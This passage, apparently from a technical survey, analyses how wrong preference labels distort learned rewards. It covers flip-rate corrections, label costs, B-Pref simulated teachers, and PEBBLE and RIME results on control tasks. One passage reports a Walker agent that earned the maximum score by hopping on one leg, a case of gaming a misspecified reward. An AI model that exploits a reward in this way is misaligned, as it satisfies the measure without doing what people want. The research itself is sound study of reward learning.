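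In this example the middle fragment stays halfway between the others because the true gaps are equal. When the gaps are unequal, wrong labels change their ratio, and this can change which decision looks best. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with a 25% chance of winning 4 and a 75% chance of losing 1. The gamble is worth +0.25 on average. With 10% of labels flipped, the fitted reward places the win 2.05 above playing safe and the loss 0.78 below it, so the gamble appears to be worth −0.07. Adding an equal number of comparisons between the win and the loss changes these gaps to 1.81 and 0.66, and the gamble still looks worse than playing safe, at −0.04. Normalising the rewards afterwards would not restore the true ratio of 4 to 1, which has fallen below 3 to 1 in both cases.

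*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also reports that wrong labels affected the size of reward differences and their order differently. In an experiment that swapped labels at random in language-model data, the mean predicted margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one, but accuracy on pairs did not fall correspondingly.

### Allowing for random answers

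Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are uniformly random, so their loss uses 0.05 + 0.9P in place of the Bradley–Terry probability P. This is the flip formula with ε = 0.05, because half of the random answers match the choice the person would have made.

In the imitation library, `noise_prob` sets the assumed share of random answers. The default is zero, which applies no correction. A user who expects 10% of labels to be flipped would set it to 0.2, because a random answer is right half the time.

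The correction reduces the influence of labels that contradict a confident prediction. Without it, the gradient of the loss from such a label, taken with respect to the predicted difference, has magnitude 0.95 when that difference is 3 and 0.99 when it is 5. With the 10% assumption, these values fall to 0.44 and 0.11. This limits the effect of flipped labels on the reward, but it also means that correct labels take longer to change a confident prediction that is wrong.

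If the assumed flip rate is *a* and the real one is ε, the fitted probability P satisfies

$$P - \tfrac12 = \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2a}\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

When the assumed rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains. With a = 5% and ε = 10%, the two neighbouring gaps in the three-fragment example each appear to be 1.65 and the outer gap 2.56. The neighbouring gaps still don't sum to the outer gap, but every gap is closer to the truth than with no correction.

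When the assumed rate is too high, the fitted differences are too large. With an assumed rate of a = 10% and a true rate of ε = 5%, a true difference of 1 becomes 1.15 and a difference of 2 becomes 2.56. Above about 2.8, the formula would require a probability greater than 1, so the fitted difference grows without limit, as it does with deterministic labels. The penalty that Christiano and colleagues put on large weights would restrain this growth. They adjust it to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Assuming too low a rate is the milder mistake, since it never does worse than ignoring the flips.

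Very easy pairs are the best place to look for the real flip rate, because nearly every wrong answer there is a flip. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known, and in practice tune it by cross-validation. Even then, someone has to assume that most labels are right, because labels with 10% flips from one reward look exactly like labels with 90% flips from the opposite reward. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that their loss stays the same if we reverse every label and also swap trust for distrust.

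Chowdhury and colleagues compare two other corrections, both of which amount to changing the label. The first is *label smoothing*, which replaces 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε. This applies the flip formula a second time, even though the result resembles a genuine soft label. In the three-fragment example, where the true difference is 4, smoothing lowers the fitted difference from 2.05 to 1.44. Smoothing may still reduce overfitting, but it increases the bias that flips cause.

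Their own correction moves the labels the other way. At a flip rate of 10%, it is equivalent to replacing 1 with 1.125 and 0 with −0.125. These targets are not probabilities, but their average is exactly p. Since the loss is linear in the label, the average gradient is the same as with unflipped labels. But the targets are further apart, so the gradient varies more from label to label. A network large enough to fit every pair separately could also push this loss down without limit, because with a target above 1 the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two fragments' fitted rewards grows.

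### The cost in labels

Flips also make the estimate less precise, even when we know the flip rate and correct for it. For two nearly equal fragments, *n* labels give the estimated difference a standard error of about

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2}{(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}}$$

The number of labels needed for a given precision therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels without flips, 625 at a flip rate of 10%, 2,500 at 30% and 10,000 at 40%.

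*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same effect for a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model. Flipped labels multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε but do not reduce the updates' variance, so the useful part of each update shrinks relative to the noise.

When two fragments are far apart in reward, flipped labels make the size of the gap much harder to measure. Estimating a difference of 5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 labels without flips and about 330,000 with a flip rate of 10%. This is because honest answers favour the worse fragment only about 0.7% of the time, and the flips add fifteen times as many false answers that favour it. Learning which fragment is better still takes few labels, since a majority of five gets it right 99% of the time.

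Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound for their corrected loss with the same dependence on the flip rate. Their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean ones to bring the policy within a given distance of the best achievable reward. They assume random flips at a known rate, bounded features, and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in those features apart from a normalising constant. The original model's responses must also vary in every relevant direction, because more labels can't help with features that never appear. They extend the loss itself to reward-model training, where the same argument about the average gradient applies.

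### Generalisation when only the order counts

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study how often a language model trained on uncorrected flipped labels ranks a new pair wrongly. This is a less demanding measure than the size of the gaps. Their theorem covers DPO and two related losses after a limited number of training steps, rather than at the minimum of the loss.

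The data in the theorem have a simple form. Each prompt becomes a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the points cluster around two directions. In one cluster the first of two single-word responses is always better, and in the other cluster the second is. (The distribution within each cluster is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions.) If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero up to a flip rate of

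$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}\right)$$

where N is the number of labels and γ measures how tight the clusters are. With enough labels, the training therefore tolerates almost any flip rate below one half. The number required grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors, so loose clusters and frequent flips multiply each other's cost. Close to a flip rate of one half, the error rises roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

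Im and Li checked this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, using statements that express or reject particular attitudes. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points and averaged ten runs. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for statements about willingness to make acausal trades, which were well separated inside the model, than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, which were less separated. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets more widely and withstood flips best, while a smaller model was worst at both.

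These results agree with the flip formula, which preserves order at any flip rate below one half. They don't show that the model learned the right differences in reward, because the error measure depends only on the sign of the predicted margin and would be the same if every margin were halved.

### A third of the labels wrong, and much the same scaling curve

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) seems to show that reward models tolerate a great deal of label noise. Its reward models were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons of language-model responses. Their performance grew with the number of comparisons in nearly the same way even when 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

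The experimenters took the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and drew each label once from the Bradley–Terry model, so the noise is choice randomness rather than flips. Most of the reversed labels therefore fall on pairs of similar quality, where picking the wrong response matters little, and the loss already accounts for them. Under the formula for near ties, a constant flip rate of 33.6% would multiply the labels needed by about nine, but the study provides no evidence about that case.

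The outcome is the true reward of a response that the fitted reward model picks from a large set. In theory, the average gain over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2sM)\}}$$

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards, s is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, and K limits how far the policy may move from the original. The dependence on M follows from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of the logarithm of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by 40%.

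This upper bound is the same with noisy and noiseless labels. To show that a policy can achieve the same rate of growth, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset in which every response in a chosen group is compared with every other, so the noise in each response's share of wins averages out. Noise then lowers the constant factor but doesn't change the form of the growth. They assume independent, normally distributed true rewards, pairs chosen without knowledge of those rewards, and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

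In the experiment, by contrast, each response appeared in only one pair, so any averaging had to happen through the weights that the responses share. When the policy picked the highest-scoring of N responses, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. A plain logarithm fitted the noisy results slightly better, at 95.4%. For the middle-sized model, the predicted curve's figure fell from 98.9% to 96.3%, and the largest model was tested only on noiseless labels. These percentages don't measure how much the noise reduced the reward, because a noisy curve can have the same shape and still lie lower.

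### Telling a flip from an honest choice

If we could identify the flipped labels, we could remove or reverse them instead of correcting for an average flip rate. Luo and colleagues calculate how accurately anyone could identify them from one label per pair. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when the true reward is known, where d is the true difference in returns. The error rate is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3.

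Flips are usually less common than that, so a surprising label is less likely to be one. At a flip rate of 10%, a label that favours the worse fragment has a 23% chance of being a flip when the difference is 1, and a 94% chance when it is 5. The chance passes one half at a difference of 2.2, which is also the cap on the apparent difference. Below 2.2, most labels that favour the worse fragment are the person's actual choices under the Bradley–Terry model, and deleting them would make the person seem more consistent than they are.

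Luo and colleagues also show that identifying every flipped label among n comparisons requires differences in true reward of the order of ln n, or about 9 for 10,000 comparisons. In practice nobody knows the true reward, so flipped labels have to be identified from the model's own predictions. Liang and colleagues calculate how accurate those predictions must be before flipped labels reliably have a higher loss than clean ones. If people prefer the better response 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, the predictions must already be within 4 percentage points of their final values.

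### Errors that depend on what the fragments contain

Suppose a robot carries a tray of drinks, and the true reward is 1 for every metre walked and −2 for every spill. A labeller tends to overlook spills and judges the fragments as though each spill had a reward of only −0.5. In fragment A the robot walks 5 metres and spills 2 drinks. In fragment B it walks 3 metres and spills nothing. The true returns are 1 for A and 3 for B, so an accurate labeller at a temperature of 1 would choose B 88% of the time. This labeller judges the returns to be 4 and 3, and so chooses A 73% of the time.

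Collecting more labels doesn't fix this. A reward model with one weight for metres and one for spills converges to weights of 1 and −0.5. A hundred times as many answers would make the standard error ten times smaller, but the spill weight would still converge to −0.5, not −2. The fitted model also predicts this labeller's future answers as well as any model could, so held-out comparisons from the same person don't reveal the error.

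The overall error rate can look harmless too. If one pair in twenty resembles A and B and the labeller judges all the others accurately, the habit adds only about 3 percentage points to the share of wrong labels. If every label instead had the same 30% chance of being flipped, far more labels would be wrong, but with enough data the fitted reward would still rank every pair correctly.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the constant flip rate with one that varies from pair to pair. In this model, the labeller has a flip rate of 80% on pairs like A and B and zero on pairs with equal numbers of spills. Wherever the rate exceeds one half, the labels favour the wrong fragment. Setting `noise_prob` does not help, because it applies the same rate to every pair and cannot reverse a consistent majority. Im and Li remark that their theorem should still apply, with the average flip rate,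 when each label has its own probability of being flipped. But their argument depends only on how many labels are flipped, not on which pairs they belong to, so the remark does not seem to cover a case like the spills.

Some errors average out even though they look systematic. If a labeller sometimes picks whichever clip is on the left, and the program places the clips at random, the habit favours neither fragment and acts like a share of random answers. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that this kind of position bias adds only variance to the average update, provided that the presentation order does not depend on the actions. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* likewise treats asymmetric noise as symmetric. For example, if labellers miss a better clip on the right 30% of the time and one on the left 10% of the time, random placement turns this into a constant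 flip rate of 20%. Randomisation does not help with the spills, because they are part of what makes one fragment worse.

Luo and colleagues prove a recovery result for flips that may depend on the features of a pair. Their method gives each label its own weight and can reverse labels that the fitted model strongly contradicts. The proof requires a reward that is linear in the features, true differences that grow with the size of the dataset, and a first fit that already points in the right direction. In the tray example, the first fit gives the spills a weight of −0.5 and ranks A and B as the labeller did, so the method would have no basis for down-weighting or reversing those labels. Labels from ten more people who overlook spills would only reinforce the −0.5, so detecting the error would require evidence from outside the dataset, such as a count of the spills or labels from someone who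 notices them.

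## Experiments with simulated teachers in control tasks

When a policy trained on a person's comparisons performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the labels or the training caused the problem, because the person's true reward is unknown. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter knows the true reward, hides it from the agent, and can use it to score the trained policy. Simulated labels are also free and instant, so it is easy to repeat an experiment ten times.

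### Error-free labels

The simplest simulated teacher gives deterministic labels, with 0.5 when two fragments have equal returns. Christiano and colleagues used it on eight simulated robot tasks with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels, averaging five runs for each setting. With 700 labels, the policies came close to those trained directly on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than the directly trained policies.

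An agent can perform better when trained on a learned reward model than on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the model rewards any behaviour that usually precedes high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. A good policy score therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has recovered the true reward.

The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 labels, the policies matched or came close to directly trained ones on BeamRider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. In Pong, collecting all the labels at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies.

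The teacher's labels were deterministic, but the reward model assumed Bradley–Terry choices plus 10% random answers. The size of the predicted differences therefore depended on the penalty on large weights and on reward normalisation. The model could still rank the fragments correctly, and on the robot tasks this was evidently enough. One likely reason is that the true rewards in those tasks depend on distances, positions and speeds, which vary continuously, so the fragments' total rewards take many different values that can be compared, as in the coins and gems example.

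### The B-Pref teachers

Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark because real labellers make errors and earlier simulated teachers mostly did not. Their program takes a pair of fragments and goes through four steps:

1. If neither fragment's true return reaches the skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the two returns differ by less than the tie threshold, it gives the label 0.5.
3. Otherwise, it picks a fragment at random, using the probability below.
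4. It reverses that choice with probability ε, the mistake rate.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_\gamma(\sigma^1) - R_\gamma(\sigma^2))}}, \qquad R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where H is the number of steps in the fragment, r_t is the true reward at step t, and β is the rationality constant, the inverse of the temperature. The factor γ models short memory. At γ = 0.9, the last step has full weight, the one before it has a weight of 0.9, and so on backwards. In a 50-step fragment, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the total weight and the first step less than 1%. (The discount factor in the imitation library works the other way round and gives less weight to later steps.)

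For the pair from the first section with returns of 3 and 2, short memory changes the returns to 2.67 and 1.71. With β = 1, the teacher then picks the first fragment 72% of the time, and a 10% mistake rate lowers this to 68%. The teacher's first two steps use plain sums, so short memory doesn't affect them, and a teacher with short memory can still recognise ties perfectly.

The benchmark has six teachers. The Oracle has an infinite β, no forgetting, no mistakes and both thresholds at zero. Each of the others changes one of these settings.

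| Teacher | Change from the Oracle | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Deterministic |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Sampled, with choice randomness |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Deterministic, then flipped 10% of the time |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Deterministic, with structured error |
| Equal | Tie threshold above zero | Deterministic, with 0.5 for close pairs |
| Skip | Skip threshold above zero | Deterministic, with no label when both fragments do badly |

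(The supplement lists a mistake rate of 0 for the Mistake teacher, which is presumably a misprint.)

The two thresholds change as the agent learns, since each is 10% of the current policy's average return over the length of a fragment. If the policy averages 400 over a 1,000-step episode, it averages 20 per 50-step fragment, so the threshold is 2. The Equal teacher would call a tie between fragments with returns of 20 and 21, and the Skip teacher would discard a pair with returns of 1 and 1.5.

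Lee and colleagues tested two walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, and two tasks for a robot arm, Button Press and Sweep Into. The agent received joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, and the true reward gave frequent feedback. The normalised score is the policy's average true return divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward. For example, a policy with a return of 720 scores 0.8 if the policy trained on the true reward gets 900. They used success rates for the arm tasks. They ran each condition ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

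### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

B-Pref compares two learning algorithms. One, PrefPPO, is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO. PPO learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour, so it works well with a changing reward but has to keep collecting new experience.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced an alternative that reuses old experience. The agent first explores without a task, earning a bonus for reaching states far from those it has visited, so that the first fragments show more varied behaviour than random actions would produce. It then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update.

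With 1,400 error-free labels, PEBBLE matched direct training on three walking and running tasks. PrefPPO, with up to 2,100 labels, did not match its own direct-training baseline. For the B-Pref comparison, Lee and colleagues gave both algorithms the exploration phase and chose pairs on which three reward models disagreed. They also limited each model's reward to between −1 and 1 per step, which stops deterministic labels from pushing the rewards up indefinitely.

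### How much wrong labels hurt

In the B-Pref results, PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues present these scores as charts, but Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran the B-Pref teachers and published tables in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Their scores for PEBBLE, averaged over ten runs, are below. They call the Stoc teacher "Noisy".

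| Task and number of labels | Oracle | Mistake | Noisy | Myopic | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

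B-Pref measured performance after training had levelled off, while the scores in the table are averaged over all of training. A teacher that only slows the agent's learning therefore lowers these scores, even if the final policy is just as good.

The clearest effect was on Quadruped, where a 10% mistake rate lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.55. The standard deviations across runs were 0.15 and 0.19, so the gap is about five standard errors. Doubling the number of labels from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the score with the Mistake teacher only from 0.53 to 0.55.

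On Quadruped, 2,000 labels with mistakes did about as well as 500 without (0.55 and 0.56). On Walker, 1,000 labels with mistakes did about as well as 500 without (0.76 and 0.74). Mistakes therefore raised the number of labels needed by a factor of about four on Quadruped and two on Walker. The formula for nearly equal fragments in the previous section gives a factor of about 1.6 at this flip rate, but it assumes a fixed set of pairs, whereas here the agent produces the fragments. A poor reward model early on leads to poor behaviour, so the next comparisons are between poor fragments. This could explain why the factors are larger here, though neither experiment tests it.

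Mistakes made little difference when there were very few labels. At 50 labels on Walker, PEBBLE scored between 0.18 and 0.23 with every teacher. The effect of mistakes also depended on the algorithm. On Cheetah, PrefPPO scored 0.71 with 1,000 Oracle labels and 0.72 with 1,000 Mistake labels.

The Sweep Into row is weak evidence that the randomness itself helped. The Noisy teacher scored 0.51 and the Oracle 0.28, and Noisy also did better with 2,500 and 5,000 labels. Sampled labels carry information about the size of differences that deterministic labels lack, which could explain these results. But that information should have been easiest to use with 20,000 labels, where the Oracle was ahead, 0.53 to 0.47. The runs also varied widely.

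Metcalf and colleagues designed their experiments to test a different reward network, which also learns to predict the next state from all of the agent's experience, labelled or not. On Quadruped with 2,000 labels, the better version of this network raised the Oracle score from 0.94 to 1.3, the Noisy score from 0.56 to 1.0, and the Mistake score from 0.55 to 0.70. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the benefit is especially large when labels are wrong. Here, the Noisy score did rise more than the Oracle score, but the Mistake score rose less.

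Lee and colleagues used label smoothing to reduce the harm from mistaken labels, changing the labels 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. In five runs on Walker with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, the gains were marginal. This fits the mathematics in the previous section, where this much smoothing lowers the cap on the apparent difference from 2.2 to 1.8 when 10% of labels are flipped. Lee and colleagues describe the smoothing as following Christiano and colleagues, who in fact adjusted the model's predicted probability and left the label unchanged. Adjusting the prediction has the opposite effect on the fitted differences, so the B-Pref test provides no evidence about Christiano and colleagues' correction.

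### Ties and skipped pairs

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that the Equal and Skip teachers produced better policies than the Oracle, whose labels are never wrong. For the Equal teacher, a plausible reason is how it labels near-ties. Suppose two fragments have true returns of 20.0 and 20.1. The Oracle prefers the second, and training pushes their predicted returns apart as strongly as if the true returns were 20 and 40. The Equal teacher labels near-ties 0.5, which pulls the predicted returns together and is much closer to the truth. Its labels are therefore a crude form of soft label with three possible values.

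Another B-Pref result suggests that close pairs are worth asking about. With the Equal teacher on Quadruped, choosing pairs by the reward models' uncertainty produced more tie labels and better policies than other ways of choosing pairs.

The published numbers point the same way but are less convincing. In Metcalf and colleagues' tables, Equal scored higher than the Oracle on Quadruped at each of four budgets from 250 to 2,000 labels, but the largest gap, about 0.16, is less than two standard errors. The Skip scores show how easily such a gap can arise by chance. Metcalf and colleagues describe their Skip teacher as the Oracle with a random 10% of the pairs thrown away. If that description is accurate, Skip's true effect is close to zero or slightly negative. Yet it scored 0.05 to 0.09 above the Oracle on Quadruped at all four budgets, and 0.15 below it on Cheetah with 500 labels. The advantage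 of ties may be real, but it is about the same size as these unexplained differences, while the harm from mistakes on Quadruped is more than twice as large.

In B-Pref itself, Skip follows a different rule, removing pairs in which both fragments do badly. This could help by excluding comparisons between two kinds of failure, but Lee and colleagues didn't test why it worked.

### The same rationality constant, different amounts of noise

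The error rate of a teacher with β = 1 depends on the scale of the task's rewards, whereas a mistake rate of 10% means the same thing in every task. Suppose one 50-step fragment earns 0.50 per step and another earns 0.44. Their returns are 25 and 22, so a teacher with β = 1 picks the worse one about 5% of the time. If every reward were ten times smaller, the behaviour and the best policy would be the same, but the returns would be 2.5 and 2.2, and the teacher would pick the worse fragment 43% of the time. If every reward were ten times larger than the original, the returns would differ by 30 and the teacher would practically never make an error.

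Fragment length has a similar effect. B-Pref uses 50-step fragments for walking and 25-step fragments for the robot arm. With the original rewards of 0.50 and 0.44 per step, shortening the fragments from 50 steps to 25 reduces the difference in total reward from 3 to 1.5 and raises the error rate from 5% to 18%. The amount of noise can also change during training, because fragments from an untrained policy may all earn almost no reward and so differ very little. Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree probably increases the noise too, if those pairs tend to have similar total rewards.

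Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for ties and skips relative to the policy's average return to address the problem of scale, but they left β at 1 for every task. In the table above, the Noisy teacher did as much harm as the Mistake teacher on Quadruped and none on Button Press. Quadruped may be more sensitive to random choices, or the Noisy teacher may have made more errors there. The share of wrong labels in each task would help to decide between these explanations, but the published scores don't include it.

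One solution is the rescaling in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, which fixes the average preference probability at 0.9. A teacher that drew its labels from those probabilities would pick the worse trajectory about 10% of the time. This matches the Mistake teacher's error rate, but the errors would be concentrated on close pairs. Comparing the two teachers on one task would show whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled. The B-Pref settings can't isolate this effect because their overall error rates may also differ.

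### The missing test of soft against sampled labels

A direct test would train one reward model on exact preference probabilities and another on labels drawn from those probabilities, keeping the task, the pairs and everything else the same. A search found no such experiment in control tasks.

Knox and colleagues come fairly close to testing the effects of both label noise and soft labels. They trained reward models on deterministic labels and on labels sampled using the unscaled true reward, but not on exact probabilities. They mainly wanted to compare summed reward with regret, and regret did better with both kinds of label. They also point out that scaling up the reward makes sampled labels almost deterministic, so the difference between the two kinds of label also depends on the reward's scale.

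Christiano and colleagues tested labels with even more information than a probability. Their simulated teacher reported each fragment's true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. More informative labels evidently don't guarantee a better policy. But this experiment changed the loss function along with the labels, so it doesn't show how well probability labels would work with the usual loss.

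*ResponseRank* includes a control-task experiment in which a simulated teacher gives a preference and a response time, which is shorter when one fragment is clearly better. Added noise makes both less reliable. The experiment tests whether a reward model can use a rough signal of preference strength. Such a signal is more realistic than an exact probability, but the experiment doesn't test how learning from exact probabilities affects the reward model.

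In theory, soft labels should help most when labels are few and the teacher's choices are very random, and their advantage should shrink as sampled labels accumulate. Detecting this advantage could take many runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, as they often do in Metcalf and colleagues' tables, a difference of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only with about 32 runs per condition, and ten would probably be too few to detect it. Fixing the set of pairs in advance would also help, because in the usual training loop the first label that differs between conditions changes the policy and therefore all later comparisons.

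### Invented errors, one at a time

The designer of a simulated teacher decides what its errors look like. The 10% mistake rate and the discount of 0.9 are reasonable guesses, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their teachers behaves as people do. Except for Myopic, the teachers make errors that depend at most on the fragments' returns, not on what happens in them. None of the six matches a labeller who overlooks spilled drinks, for example. The next section covers later experiments that address part of this gap by making errors depend on the features of fragments.

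Changing one setting at a time shows the effect of each error alone, but real labellers make several kinds of error at once, and the effects don't add up. For example, the Stoc teacher has to choose even between nearly equal fragments, where it makes most of its errors. With β = 1, a tie threshold of 2 would remove every pair on which its error rate is above 12%. A person who answers at random on close pairs but can click "tie" may therefore do much less harm than Stoc. B-Pref's program could simulate this person, but none of its six standard teachers does.

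The score is also a valid measure of success only if the benchmark's reward matches what people want. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on Walker's own reward got the maximum score while hopping on one leg. After 200 comparisons by a human, the agent walked on both legs. An error-free simulated teacher would not have corrected the hopping, and the normalised score would have counted it as a complete success.

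## Experiments on filtering and correcting wrong labels

The random-answer correction makes the same allowance for error in every label. Several newer methods instead try to find which labels are wrong, or change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. The best-tested method clearly helps when a simulated teacher flips 10 or 20% of its labels at random. Its results on structured errors are mixed, because it can detect a wrong label only if the reward model already predicts the right answer.

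### How RIME sorts labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to PEBBLE. Before each update of the reward model, the program compares every stored label with the model's current prediction. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the prediction, reverses those that contradict it very strongly, and leaves the rest out of the update.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a label of 0 or 1, it equals the cross-entropy loss.

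To set the threshold, suppose that no correct label has a loss above ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and every wrong answer at most 1 − e^(−ρ). A wrong label's loss is therefore at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is about −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta s$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter more lenient early in training and when the policy reaches unfamiliar situations and the losses fluctuate. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. The argument for the threshold therefore holds only if the filter has been selecting correct labels.

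Suppose the reward model already predicts the correct difference of 1 for the pair with true returns of 3 and 2. A label that favours the second fragment then has a loss of 1.31. If ρ is 0.9 and s is 0.4, the threshold starts at 1.76, so RIME keeps the label. Once β has fallen to 1, the threshold is 0.96 and RIME discards it. If the model later predicts a difference of 7, the loss rises to 7.0. This is above RIME's upper limit of 6.9, which corresponds to a predicted probability of one in a thousand, so RIME reverses the label and trains on it as a preference for the first fragment.

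In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. At these values, the filter drops labels to which the reward model gives less than a 38% chance on Walker or a 49% chance on Button Press, so on Button Press it drops almost every label that contradicts the model. This suits a teacher whose labels are always right unless flipped. But a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model sometimes picks the worse fragment, and dropping those answers would lose information about how much better one fragment is than the other.

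A filter based on the model's predictions also needs a reasonable model to start from. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus, so that it doesn't start from random weights. When the first labels arrive, the agent also keeps its learned estimates of future reward, whereas PEBBLE resets them. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start, and found that without it performance fell sharply when training on labels began.

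### Results as the flip rate rises

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME mainly with the Mistake teacher from B-Pref, at flip rates above the original 10%. The table shows five-run averages of true return for Walker and Quadruped and of success rate for the arm tasks.

| Task and number of labels | RIME, 10% flips | RIME, 20% | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 10% | PEBBLE, 20% | PEBBLE, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
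| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |

On every task, RIME with 20% of labels flipped did about as well as PEBBLE with 10% flipped, or better. With 30% flipped, RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE on Quadruped or Hammer with these numbers of labels. With twice as many labels and 30% still flipped, RIME scored 741 on Walker, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, and succeeded 80% of the time on Button Press, compared with 22% for PEBBLE.

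Adding labels helped less at higher flip rates. With 40% of labels flipped on Walker, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raised RIME's return only from 498 to 555. By the formula for nearly equal fragments, those 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, while 500 labels at a 10% flip rate carry about as much as 320. Yet RIME scored 909 with the 500 less noisy labels. The formula is only a rough guide here, but the gap suggests that the filter wastes much of the information in very noisy labels. Cheng and colleagues also tried a flip rate of 50%, at which labels contain no information, and RIME still scored 217 with 10,000 of them. Low returns on Walker are therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned anything from its labels.

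The filter and the warm start helped much more together than separately. On Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% flips, PEBBLE scored 431 on its own, 457 with the filter, 483 with the warm start, and 741 with both. With 500 labels and 10% flips, the filter alone scored 688, below PEBBLE's 749, though this difference is smaller than the spread between runs. On Walker, reversing labels added less than dropping them, and the score without reversal was still 693. On Button Press, leaving out the reversal lowered success from 80% to 51%.

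Adaptive denoising training, a simpler method than RIME, achieved much of the same benefit. It drops the labels with the largest losses, gradually raising the share it drops, here to a limit of 30%. With 30% of labels flipped, it scored 295 on Quadruped and 74% on Button Press, compared with RIME's 301 and 80%, but it did worse on Walker and Hammer. The 30% limit happened to match the true flip rate, which a user wouldn't normally know. Label smoothing made almost no difference to PEBBLE, which is consistent with the mathematics of flipped labels.

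### Five students and a backflip

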